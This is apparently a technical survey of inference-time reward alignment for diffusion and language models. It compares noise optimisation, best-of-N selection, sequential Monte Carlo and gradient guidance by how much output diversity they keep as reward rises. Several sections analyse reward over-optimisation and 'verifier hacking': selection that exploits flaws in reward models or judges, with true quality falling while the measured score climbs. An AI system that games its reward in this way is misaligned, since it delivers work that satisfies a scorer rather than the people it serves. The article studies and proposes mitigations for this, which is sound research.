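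These results are good evidence that reward can rise modestly without much loss of variety, but they provide little evidence about larger increases. In the paper's main test, which used other prompts, the Aesthetic Score rose only from 5.34 to 5.46, while PickScore rose from 21.93 to 22.72, a bigger gain than on the diversity prompts. The diversity comparison stops at step 800 because the Aesthetic Score model had the shortest training run, although the configuration for single-reward training allows 5,000 steps. The comparison may therefore leave out any diversity lost later in the PickScore and ImageReward runs.

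Two further experiments show that it is hard to raise LeNO's reward much further. When Kim and colleagues applied two or four corrections in sequence instead of one, the reward followed almost the same curve during training. They also varied the weight of the KL penalty while optimising ImageReward. A weight of 0.01 gave a gain of 0.25, while a weight of 1 gave only 0.01. Without the penalty, the gain was 0.19 and training was less stable. They did not report diversity at each weight, which would have shown how much diversity was lost as the reward rose.

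Losing rare outputs can also have little effect on the average distance. Suppose that one picture in a hundred is of an unusual kind, twice as far from the ordinary pictures as the ordinary pictures are from each other. Removing the unusual kind would lower the average distance by about 2%. During LeNO's training, diversity fell as low as 97.7% of the base model's by LPIPS and 98.0% by DINO, so the measurements could not rule out such a loss.

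Measures of within-prompt diversity can also miss a change of style that all the pictures share. If a correction gave every picture the same golden light, two pictures of a cat could remain as different from each other as before. Kim and colleagues note that they measured within-prompt diversity and perceptual quality, but did not measure distribution-level fidelity with a metric such as FID.

### A measurable cost in proteins

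LeNO's clearest loss of variety was in protein design, where the reward also rose much more. The frozen model generates a protein backbone, the three-dimensional path of the chain without its side groups. A backbone is useful only if some sequence of amino acids would fold into it. To test this, Kim and colleagues used one program to design sequences for each backbone and another to predict how those sequences fold. They counted a backbone as designable if the closest predicted structure was within 2 ångströms of it, by a standard measure of average deviation.

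This pipeline gives no usable gradient and takes much longer than generating the backbone. LeNO uses it only during training. ZeNO, an earlier method, searches separately for each backbone, which took 480 pipeline runs per backbone in this test. Kim and colleagues tried both methods on a smaller and a larger generator, with 10 backbones for each protein length. Higher clustering scores and lower pairwise similarity indicate more variety.

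| Generator and method | Designable | Clustering score | Pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, base model | 15% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Smaller, ZeNO | 28% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Smaller, LeNO | 31% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Larger, base model | 29% | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Larger, ZeNO | 40% | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Larger, LeNO | 42% | 0.66 | 0.38 |

On the smaller generator, LeNO doubled the share of designable backbones, from one or two in ten to about three, and made the structures somewhat more alike. The clustering score barely changed, so diversity was far from collapsing. Some of the lost diversity may be harmless, because badly formed backbones can differ from each other in ways nobody wants. Someone who needs several different working designs is probably better off with LeNO.

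ZeNO kept slightly more variety than LeNO at nearly the same rate of designability, possibly because of how it searches. In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) connect ZeNO's repeated update to Langevin dynamics, which combines steps up a gradient with fresh random noise. If it runs long enough with small steps, Langevin dynamics samples from the whole reward-tilted distribution instead of gathering at its peak. In the one-peak example above, it would keep the standard deviation near 0.22 however many steps it took, while plain ascent would keep reducing it.

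The protein results do not establish this explanation. ZeNO ran for only 30 steps, which may have been too few to approach the tilted distribution, and the differences in similarity were small. The results do suggest that a method can find better outputs without making them all alike.

### A large gain on FLUX

The largest reward gain with published diversity figures comes from Hwang and Sung. Their projection method raised Aesthetic Score on FLUX by 2.9 points, or about 12 standard deviations by the earlier estimate. They compared 1,125 optimised images with two unoptimised sets of the same size, one generated from the same starting noise and the other from fresh noise.

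| Set of images | Vendi Score | Inception Score | FID from the optimised set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, same starting noise | 6.42 | 22.33 ± 1.41 | 26.80 |
| Base model, fresh noise | 6.61 | 21.57 ± 1.29 | 26.35 |
| Optimised | 6.97 | 21.10 ± 1.75 | – |

The Vendi Score rose slightly, and the Inception Score fell by less than its stated uncertainty. Hwang and Sung conclude that their method doesn't cause mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. The scores rule out at least the most extreme form of collapse, in which every prompt produces much the same picture.

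Neither score shows whether pictures for the same prompt became more alike, because both pool images from different prompts. If one prompt asks for a horse and another for a frog, much of the variety comes from the prompts. The Inception Score would remain high even if the generator produced only one picture of each animal.

The Vendi Score does respond to variety within prompts, but a change between prompts can cancel the effect. Suppose the set contained 25 pictures of each of 45 animals, 1,125 in total. With invented similarities of 0.92 between two pictures of the same animal and 0.75 between pictures of different animals, the Vendi Score would be 6.6, like the base model's. If optimisation halved the variety within each prompt, raising 0.92 to 0.96, and made different animals slightly more distinct, lowering 0.75 to 0.70, the score would rise to 7.1. The pooled score can therefore rise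 slightly while each user sees much less variety. Scoring each prompt's images separately would show whether this had happened.

The optimised images had a slightly higher FID from the unoptimised images generated from the same starting noise than from the fresh set. If optimisation had barely changed the images, the first FID would have been close to zero. Hwang and Sung infer that the shift in distribution is systematic and not an effect of particular starting noise. It also seems that 200 iterations left little of the original images, unlike ReNO's 50 steps.

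A shift this large doesn't necessarily reduce variety. The FLUX gain requires a KL divergence of at least 70 nats, which could come entirely from moving the distribution, such as giving every animal a more attractive setting, or partly from narrowing it severely. We can't determine which from the KL estimate and the pooled scores.

In the FLUX and LeNO image studies, Hwang and Sung measured how far the whole set moved, while Kim and colleagues measured the distances within each prompt. Neither study measured both, and Kim and colleagues obtained much smaller reward gains.

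### Following diversity through a run

A single measurement at the end also doesn't show how the loss of diversity develops. A better test would plot within-prompt diversity against reward throughout optimisation, continuing well past the point where held-out scores begin to fall. LeNO's record of diversity during training comes closest, but its rewards stay in the range where little loss is likely. The plot mentioned earlier from *It's Never Too Late* covers a whole run of noise optimisation, but the objective in that run is diversity itself, with a small weight on matching the prompt. The plot therefore doesn't show what happens to diversity when the objective is something else.

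Some researchers now treat lost diversity as a sign of over-optimising the reward. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimises for Aesthetic Score and small JPEG files, and checks for over-optimisation with LPIPS diversity and ImageReward. Using both measures is sensible because a set of images can lose either its variety or its match to the prompts without losing the other.

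*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) gives the most direct report of diversity collapsing as search effort increases. Its experiments searched for better starting noise, using CLIP and DINO to score the resulting images. As the search used more compute, the variance among the samples fell significantly, eventually ending in mode collapse. The paper calls this "Verifier Hacking" and gives two causes. Each image is scored alone, so repeating a successful image is not penalised, and an unconstrained random search converges quickly on whatever the scoring model happens to rate highly. Random search only draws candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, so a frozen model can lose variety even when every noise vector is an ordinary Gaussian draw.

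## What does choosing the best of N samples preserve?

Best-of-N is the most conservative form of inference-time alignment. It picks one of N complete samples from the base model and returns it unaltered, so it changes only how often users receive each kind of output.

Choosing the best of N samples can make a given kind of output at most N times as likely, because at least one of the N draws must be of that kind and each draw has only the base probability of being so. Sriraman and Block (2026) rely on this limit in their analysis of language models in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

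The cap protects strongly against out-of-distribution samples. By the earlier figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5, there is less than a one in $10^{62}$ chance that even the best of a million draws would use a noise vector 10% longer than usual. The cap protects much less against faults that the base model already has. If one picture in a hundred is broken and broken pictures get higher rewards than the others, best-of-50 returns a broken picture 39% of the time.

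### The divergence from the base model

An output's rank is the share of the base model's outputs that score below it. If the reward is continuous, so that no two outputs tie, the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ draws has a rank below $u$ exactly when all $N$ draws do, which has probability $u^N$, so its rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$.

Selection depends only on the reward, so outputs with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. The density $Nu^{N-1}$ is therefore also the factor by which selection multiplies the base probability of each output, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is

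$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log u\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/N$.

The table compares this divergence with the minimum, $D^2/2s^2$ from the earlier formula, that any method would need for the same gain in reward. The two middle columns assume that the base model's rewards are Gaussian.

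| N | KL from base (nats) | Gain in reward (standard deviations) | Least KL for that gain (nats) | Most that a 1% kind of output can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 14.9% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 2.25 | 2.53 | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 5.25 | over 99.9% |

Best-of-N is thus fairly efficient, but further gains soon require far more draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, with Gaussian rewards, no way of choosing among N draws can gain more than $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations on average. The longest DNO runs gained about eight standard deviations by the earlier estimate, and best-of-N would need roughly $10^{15}$ draws to match that. Much of best-of-N's reputation for safety may come from this practical limit on how far anyone can optimize with it.

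Best-of-N sampling also keeps more variety than gradient ascent at the same reward. In the earlier one-peak example, best-of-50 achieves 98.9% of the possible gain and leaves a standard deviation of 0.21. This matches the standard deviation of the reward-tilted distribution and is about twice what gradient ascent leaves.

Researchers often treated $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact divergence for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the reward prefers one of them. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, the value it would reach if the model always gave the preferred answer. The formula is nearly exact if $N^2$ times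 the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is plausible for long texts at moderate N but not for one-word answers.

In the cat example from the first section, best-of-4 returns a tabby 13% of the time, a black cat 53% and a white cat, which has the highest reward, 34%. The effective number of kinds rises from 2.45 to 2.64 because the selection favours the rarer cats. Best-of-50 returns a white cat 99.5% of the time, and the effective number falls to 1.03. The divergence is then 2.26 nats, below the formula's upper bound of 2.93.

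### Plausible samples, exploited reward

With a continuous reward, best-of-N also selects among the white cats. Half of best-of-50's outputs come from the top 1.4% of the base model's outputs for that prompt, ranked by reward. If a certain pose or background also raises the reward, it becomes common too, while features unrelated to the reward keep their original variety.

A flaw in the reward can go unnoticed at small N for the same reason. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and the number of draws. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a defect that earns it the highest possible score. Best-of-16 would return a defective output 0.16% of the time and best-of-8,192 would do so 56% of the time, although the base model could have produced each of these outputs unaided.

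Even without such a rare exploit, the program that chooses can easily pick a bad sample over a good one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 398 prompts that specify objects, counts, colours or positions. A vision-language model picked the image most likely to match the prompt, and an image counted as correct only if two different automatic judges accepted it. A single image drawn without selection was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and the image picked from 16 was correct for 58.8%. However, at least one of the 16 was correct for 75.6% of the prompts. Picking from 32 images instead raised the result only to 60.3%.

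Similar judges also missed some of the picker's mistakes. Human labellers found that 70.4% of the images picked from 16 were correct, but one of the judges, another vision-language model, accepted 77.1% of the picks. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong picks, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images drawn singly from a fine-tuned version of the same generator. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a vision-language model has already ranked each wrong pick above 15 other images, so the pick tends to have faults that such models miss. A held-out judge that is accurate on random images can therefore accept too many wrong images when they have been selected this way.

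### When more draws make answers worse

Researchers have studied this kind of over-optimisation most closely in language models, where best-of-N is the main frozen-weight method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. With such a model, drawing more samples could never lower the quality of the chosen answer, so any decline must come from ranking errors.

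Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how these errors accumulate. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers from the base model. Let $C$ measure how much more probability a good comparison policy puts on its answers than the base model does, and let $R$ be the maximum reward. Once N is large enough relative to $C$, the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's by at most about

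$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\epsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2},$$

up to a constant factor. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the draws. The second grows because selection can make the answers that the reward model misjudges up to N times as common, which can raise the mean squared error on the chosen answers to $N\epsilon^2$.

With $\epsilon=0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.04 for 16 draws and 0.91 for 8,192. These are upper limits for a given reward model, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove this growth.

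The experiments simulated best-of-N by resampling from 20,000 answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, at 8,192 draws. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The pessimistic method is a remedy the paper proposes.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
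|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The uncertainties are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 points for MATH. With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of GSM8K answers was worse than taking the first one, but with the two larger reward models it was clearly better. So whether a very large N does harm depends on how well the reward model ranks the highest-scoring answers. These are small models from 2024, and with newer reward models it may be possible to use a larger N before accuracy falls.

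*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) had already described this pattern, in which true quality first rises and then falls while the measured reward keeps rising. The paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between true and measured reward. This is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose an answer is good if it falls in the bottom half of the measured ranking or between its 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance that the selected answer is good is 60% with one draw, 44% with two, 95% with 50 and 37% with 1,000, so it changes direction twice.

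The claim holds if true quality has at most one peak when plotted against measured reward. This reasonably describes a reward model that fails only at the top of its range. Even then, the theorem does not show that a decline is inevitable, although the paper uses that word. Khalaf and colleagues also list steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise as possible outcomes.

Their experiments show that even a small error in the measured reward can make the true reward rise and then fall as N grows. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the measured reward wrong only for the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse response. From about 50 draws, a tuned alternative to best-of-N achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one. Some of these showed the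 same rise and fall, and others disagreed with the larger model so badly that it was best not to select at all.

### Softer and more pessimistic selection

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate N, but this requires estimating the N at which true quality begins to fall. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure estimates this point from a sample of answers with both measured and true rewards. The true rewards can come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. If true quality peaks at more than one N, the procedure could pick the wrong one.

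Soft best-of-N makes the choice less greedy by picking answer $i$ from the N draws with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$, where $r_i$ is its reward. The result is close to an ordinary draw when the temperature $\lambda$ is high and close to plain best-of-N when it is low. At a fixed temperature, more draws bring the output distribution closer to the reward-tilted distribution instead of pushing it ever further towards the highest reward. In the Khalaf experiments, a well-chosen temperature kept the true reward near its peak as N grew.

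Huang and colleagues argue that exponential weights can still trust extreme scores too much. Their pessimistic method gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the measured reward, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and the program estimates the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts draws with probability proportional to their weights. An answer scoring twice as far above the threshold gets only twice the weight. For a fixed $\beta$, no answer can become more than about $R/\beta$ times as common as in the base model, however many draws the program makes.

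The experimental table may make the pessimistic method look better than it is, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each test but left N at 8,192 for plain best-of-N. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method in those experiments, either in performance or in the number of draws.

Sriraman and Block also question whether average reward is the right goal. They study win rate, how often a chosen answer is truly better than an ordinary one from the base model, and prove that best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This result is more favourable because rare answers with extreme true rewards can change an average a lot but have little effect on the win rate. For someone worried about occasional disasters, the average probably matters more.

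Too large an $N$ still harms the win rate. One proposed remedy is to choose at random from the top fraction $1/M$ of the draws. With $M=16$ and 1,600 draws, for example, this returns one of the best 100 at random. As the number of draws grows, the output distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to its top sixteenth, so its divergence from the base approaches $\log 16\approx2.77$ nats. Plain best-of-16 has a smaller divergence, 1.84 nats, because it sometimes returns answers from below the top sixteenth. Random choice from the top fraction limits the exploitation of rare errors and keeps the variety within the top sixteenth, but it still requires choosing $M$.

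A cautious selector can also discard good answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a selector that scores each answer by the lowest reward that any plausible reward function gives it. In one of its examples, every candidate gets zero from some plausible function, so the selector cannot identify the good one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore adjust the degree of caution to the distribution of rewards. In their theory, greedy selection works better when extreme rewards are rare, and caution works better when they are common, because errors in the highest rewards then matter more. They report better results than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

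For questions with short final answers, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, return the answer that best-of-N chooses most often. To find it, they repeatedly resample the available answers and record the winner each time. This improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. The method makes sense when one answer is correct, but it doesn't suit people who want varied stories or suggestions, because it always returns the most common winner.

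### The diversity of text

The formula gives a rough idea of how much variety to expect. If a language model had 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, best-of-50 would leave about as much variety as 53 equally likely responses. Whether a reader would notice the loss depends on how different the remaining responses are, which KL divergence does not measure.

Direct measurements are scarce. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary and best-of-2 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, both with a statistical watermark. It measured the type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) across a whole set of outputs. With best-of-2, the ratio rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 under one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 under another.

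This is weak evidence that best-of-N preserves diversity, because best-of-2 moves the distribution by at most 0.19 nats, and pooling outputs from different prompts can hide a loss of diversity within each prompt, as it can for images. For a single prompt, repeated runs of best-of-N can be more varied than ordinary sampling, as with the best-of-4 cats. The paper's statement that best-of-N reduces variety within a prompt by definition is therefore true only in the sense that one answer is less varied than the candidates it came from.

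The evidence on reward-guided decoding, which uses a reward to influence the text as the model writes it, has a similar gap. *ARGS* (2024) raised the average reward by 19.56% relative to greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word fragment. Its outputs also generally had a more diverse vocabulary. *Collab* (2025), which combines several models during decoding, also reports higher diversity than its baselines, based on how often short word sequences repeat in the generated text. This measures repetition within a text, so a method could score well even if it produced the same text every time.

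A better test compares several responses to the same prompt. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) does this with ten responses per prompt, using Rouge-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Its baselines include models fine-tuned on preferences with two common methods, PPO and DPO. But it leaves out best-of-N because another inference-time method had already achieved a higher reward with less compute.

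Two more papers provide evidence that changing the weights reduces variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered output diversity in most of its tests. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on maths-style problems with repeated sampling from the base model. Reinforcement learning produced fewer different answers on average, with a larger drop on questions the model had not yet solved.

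Neither study compares the trained model with best-of-N at the same reward. Ordinary sampling from a base model involves no selection, so it will keep more variety than sampling from a model trained to favour high rewards. To find out whether best-of-N has an advantage for text, researchers would need to compare several best-of-N responses per prompt with several from the preference-tuned model at the same reward.

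## Do resampling and guidance preserve more than noise optimisation?

Best-of-N finishes every sample before comparing them, so it spends most of its compute on outputs it discards. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares samples while the model is still generating them and drops the unpromising ones early. Most noise optimisation seeks the highest reward, whereas SMC, like soft best-of-N, aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution for a chosen temperature $\lambda$. More compute should therefore bring SMC's samples closer to that distribution, rather than push them towards ever higher rewards. *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting the tilted distribution inherently preserves diversity.

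### Resampling step by step

Feynman–Kac steering is a widely used form of SMC for diffusion models. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, generate $k$ samples side by side, called particles, using a stochastic sampler. Let $x_T$ be a particle's starting noise and $x_0$ its finished output. Each round has four parts:

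1. Propose: the frozen model takes an ordinary step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ for each particle, with fresh noise.
2. Estimate: the network predicts the finished output from $x_{t-1}$, and the reward model scores the prediction, giving $\hat r_{t-1}$.
3. Weight: each particle gets the weight $\exp\big((\hat r_{t-1}-\hat r_t)/\lambda\big)$.
4. Resample: the program draws $k$ particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

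Multiplying the weights along one path cancels the intermediate estimates. With an initial weight of $\exp(\hat r_T/\lambda)$, the product is exactly the tilt, $\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)$. Most image experiments resample at only a few steps. Copies of a particle then drift apart because each receives its own noise, whereas they would stay identical with a deterministic sampler.

The base model generates every step, so ordinary sampling could have produced each finished particle. But the effect of selection compounds with each round. Best-of-4 can make a kind of output at most four times as common. With four particles, each round of resampling can multiply its probability by up to four, so four rounds and a final choice can multiply it by up to $4^5=1{,}024$.

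Singhal and colleagues tested steering towards a rare attribute by rewarding toxic text. A classifier flagged 0.3% of ordinary outputs from MDLM, a small diffusion language model. Best-of-8 raised the share to 3.7%, while Feynman–Kac steering, an SMC method, raised it to 53.4% with eight particles. (Best-of-8 seems to exceed its eightfold limit, probably because the base rate comes from only about three toxic texts in 900.) SMC can therefore often produce outputs that best-of-N would rarely find, including ones that exploit a flaw in the reward.

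### An exact guarantee, and what it needs

As the number of particles tends to infinity, the distribution of finished particles converges to the reward-tilted distribution. This holds even if the intermediate estimates are poor, as long as the product of the weights is correct.

Resampling targets the tilted distribution only if the particle weights are correct. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) found that an algorithm in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues omitted the denominator of each weight, so it would miss that distribution even with infinitely many particles. In a test with eight particles and toxicity as the reward, the uncorrected version produced toxic text 20% of the time and the corrected version 70%.

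Real runs often use only four or eight particles, and the weights can be very uneven. Suppose the estimated rewards of four particles have risen by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. At $\lambda=1$, their resampling probabilities are 10%, 17%, 28% and 46%. At $\lambda=0.1$, the fourth particle's probability is 99.3%. Statisticians measure this unevenness with the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the $w_i$ are the normalised weights. It is 3.1 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.01 at $\lambda=0.1$.

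More particles help, but the number required can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the sampler's proposal and the target. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies this result to the starting noise. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the noise leads to a high-reward region and the reward gap is large enough, the divergence grows at least in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. When one starting vector in 1,000 is good, a run needs roughly 1,000 particles to find one reliably, which is no better than best-of-N.

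The early reward estimates are also poor. What a partial sample is really worth depends on everything it could become:

$$V_t(x_t) = \lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}\,\big|\,x_t\big].$$

Most methods replace this value with the reward of a single predicted picture. Suppose a half-formed image is equally likely to end with a reward of 2 or 0. At $\lambda=0.5$ its true value is 1.66, but the prediction is a blurred average of both outcomes, and a reward model trained on sharp pictures might give it almost any score. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) found that such predictions were close to random at the highest noise levels, even for a two-dimensional toy model. Su and colleagues point out that samples become harder to change as they become easier to judge. Later weights would correct an early mistake if there were infinitely many particles, but with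 only four, the good particle may be discarded before then.

Resampling also removes ancestors, even when the reward plays no part. If all $k$ weights are equal, two particles copy the same parent with probability $1/k$, so after $m$ rounds they share an ancestor with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^m.$$

With four particles, equal weights and four rounds of resampling, any two final particles have a 68% chance of sharing an ancestor. Uneven weights raise this chance, because the probability that two particles copy the same parent in a round is one divided by the effective sample size. Particles that share only an early ancestor can still become quite different pictures, but those that separate late differ only in details.

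### Variety within one run

Singhal and colleagues measured this loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ImageReward as the reward and four particles. They defined diversity as the average squared distance between the CLIP features of two particles. They give the tilt's strength as $1/\lambda$, converted to $\lambda$ in the table. "Early" means resampling only in the first 30 of 100 steps.

| Setting | Average reward | Best of the four | CLIP diversity |
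|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.348 |
| $\lambda=1$, early | 0.368 | 0.723 | 0.236 |
| $\lambda=1$, throughout | 0.502 | 0.763 | 0.173 |
| $\lambda=0.1$, early | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.193 |
| $\lambda=0.1$, throughout | 0.811 | 0.927 | 0.091 |

In the last row, the average particle scored about as well as the best of four independent samples, but diversity fell by 74%. In the other steered rows, the best particle scored slightly less than the best independent sample, so resampling didn't help a user who wanted one good picture. Resampling early with strong weights kept slightly more diversity than gentler resampling throughout the sampling process, at the same average reward.

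Shared ancestry is a likelier cause of most of the diversity loss than the tilted distribution itself. The scores of the independent samples suggest a standard deviation of about 0.55. With Gaussian rewards, a tilt at $\lambda=1$ would then raise the average by 0.30 and move the distribution by only 0.15 nats, which should leave most of the variety intact. Resampling throughout raised the average by 0.27, close to that prediction, yet diversity halved.

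The choice of weights matters too. Singhal and colleagues also tried a "max" potential, which weights a particle by its highest estimated reward so far instead of the latest change. This helps with ImageReward, whose scores stop at 2. A particle that reaches 2 early can't improve further, so the difference rule gives it a low weight. With four particles, the max rule raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's score on GenEval, which measures prompt matching, from 0.578 to 0.616. But their example images were less varied at the same $\lambda$.

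The max rule reuses the same high estimate at every round, so four rounds can apply up to four times the intended tilt before a final weight cancels the excess. This cancellation is exact with infinitely many particles, but it can't restore lineages that a run with few particles has already lost.

Someone who wants four different pictures can avoid shared ancestors by running SMC four times and keeping one particle from each run, which takes four times the compute.

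### Variety across separate runs

In the text experiments, each returned text came from its own run. Distinct-n measured variety as the share of word sequences of length $n$ that are different. The reward was low perplexity, meaning that another language model could predict the text well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran a test similar to Singhal and colleagues', so the table combines the two. SSD-LM is another diffusion language model.

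| Model and method | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, unsteered | 23.2 | 46% | 83% | 92% |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | 11.2 | 41% | 74% | 86% |
| SSD-LM, Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | 11.0 | 40% | 73% | 86% |
| MDLM, unsteered | 104.4 | 59% | 92% | 94% |
| MDLM, best-of-48 | 44.1 | 53% | 85% | 90% |
| MDLM, Feynman–Kac, 16 particles | 43.1 | 53% | 85% | 91% |
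| MDLM, Feynman–Kac, 48 particles | 36.7 | 52% | 83% | 89% |
| MDLM, trust-region method | 29.8 | 49% | 77% | 83% |

At nearly equal perplexity, SMC and best-of-N produced almost equally varied text, but SMC needed half or a third as many samples. Across all the MDLM rows, Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 fell as perplexity fell, regardless of method. Some of the decline may be unavoidable, because predictable text tends to reuse common words. Distinct-n also doesn't detect when texts say the same thing in different words.

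The trust-region method in the last row addresses the uneven particle weights. It keeps the base model's weights frozen and trains a small network to bias each step towards states likely to lead to high rewards, so particles move towards them before any resampling. Wang and colleagues limit the KL divergence between the distributions before and after each round of training, because a large change would make training unstable. Their method also raised a score for grammatical acceptability from 0.393 to 0.727, but its reward included that score and the reward for Feynman–Kac steering did not.

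Yadala Chanchu and colleagues address the same problem without training. In nested SMC, each particle proposes several next states, estimates the reward of each and picks one with probability proportional to its estimate. A "fully adapted" version looks ahead before it resamples, so a promising particle can produce several different next states instead of identical copies. With four particles, plain SMC made 25% of texts toxic, while the nested versions reached 39% and 40%.

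Yadala Chanchu and colleagues tested diversity with eight particles. Best-of-N had a Distinct-1 of 0.29 and a Distinct-2 of 0.74, compared with 0.26 and 0.70 to 0.71 for all three forms of SMC. The difference is small given how much more often SMC obtained the requested attribute. They attribute the limited loss to the randomness of the remaining steps, although testing one text from each run would also hide any shared ancestry.

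SMC's advantage over best-of-N is less clear for images. Singhal and colleagues report an ImageReward of 0.898 for the best of four SMC particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 0.737 for best-of-4. Wang and colleagues got 0.718 for SMC and 0.750 for best-of-N.

### Guidance changes the step itself

Gradient guidance alters where each sample goes instead of choosing among samples. If the base model draws its next state from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the guided step is

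$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\Big(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,g,\; \sigma^2 I\Big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the estimated reward. This is the correct tilted step if the value of a state is linear near $\mu$, because multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean. The formula fails when the value curves sharply or when $g$ comes from a poor early estimate.

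Each shift adds $\sigma^2\|g\|^2/2\lambda^2$ nats of KL divergence. By the chain rule and the data-processing inequality, the expected total over all steps is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the finished outputs from the base distribution. Shifts of length $\sigma$ in each of 50 steps would total 25 nats, even though each shift would be very small compared with the fresh noise.

Guidance can also move the latent away from the states the network was trained on. The next prediction, and the gradient computed from it, are then less reliable. In toy experiments by Jain and colleagues, gradient methods were unstable without a limit on gradient size.

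Singhal and colleagues tested guidance and Feynman–Kac steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance raised ImageReward from 0.187 to 0.668, but the held-out HPS score stayed at 0.245 and GenEval rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Feynman–Kac steering with four particles raised all three, to 0.898, 0.263 and 0.54, in less than half the time guidance took. The higher ImageReward under guidance therefore seems to have come mostly from features that raise only that reward model's score.

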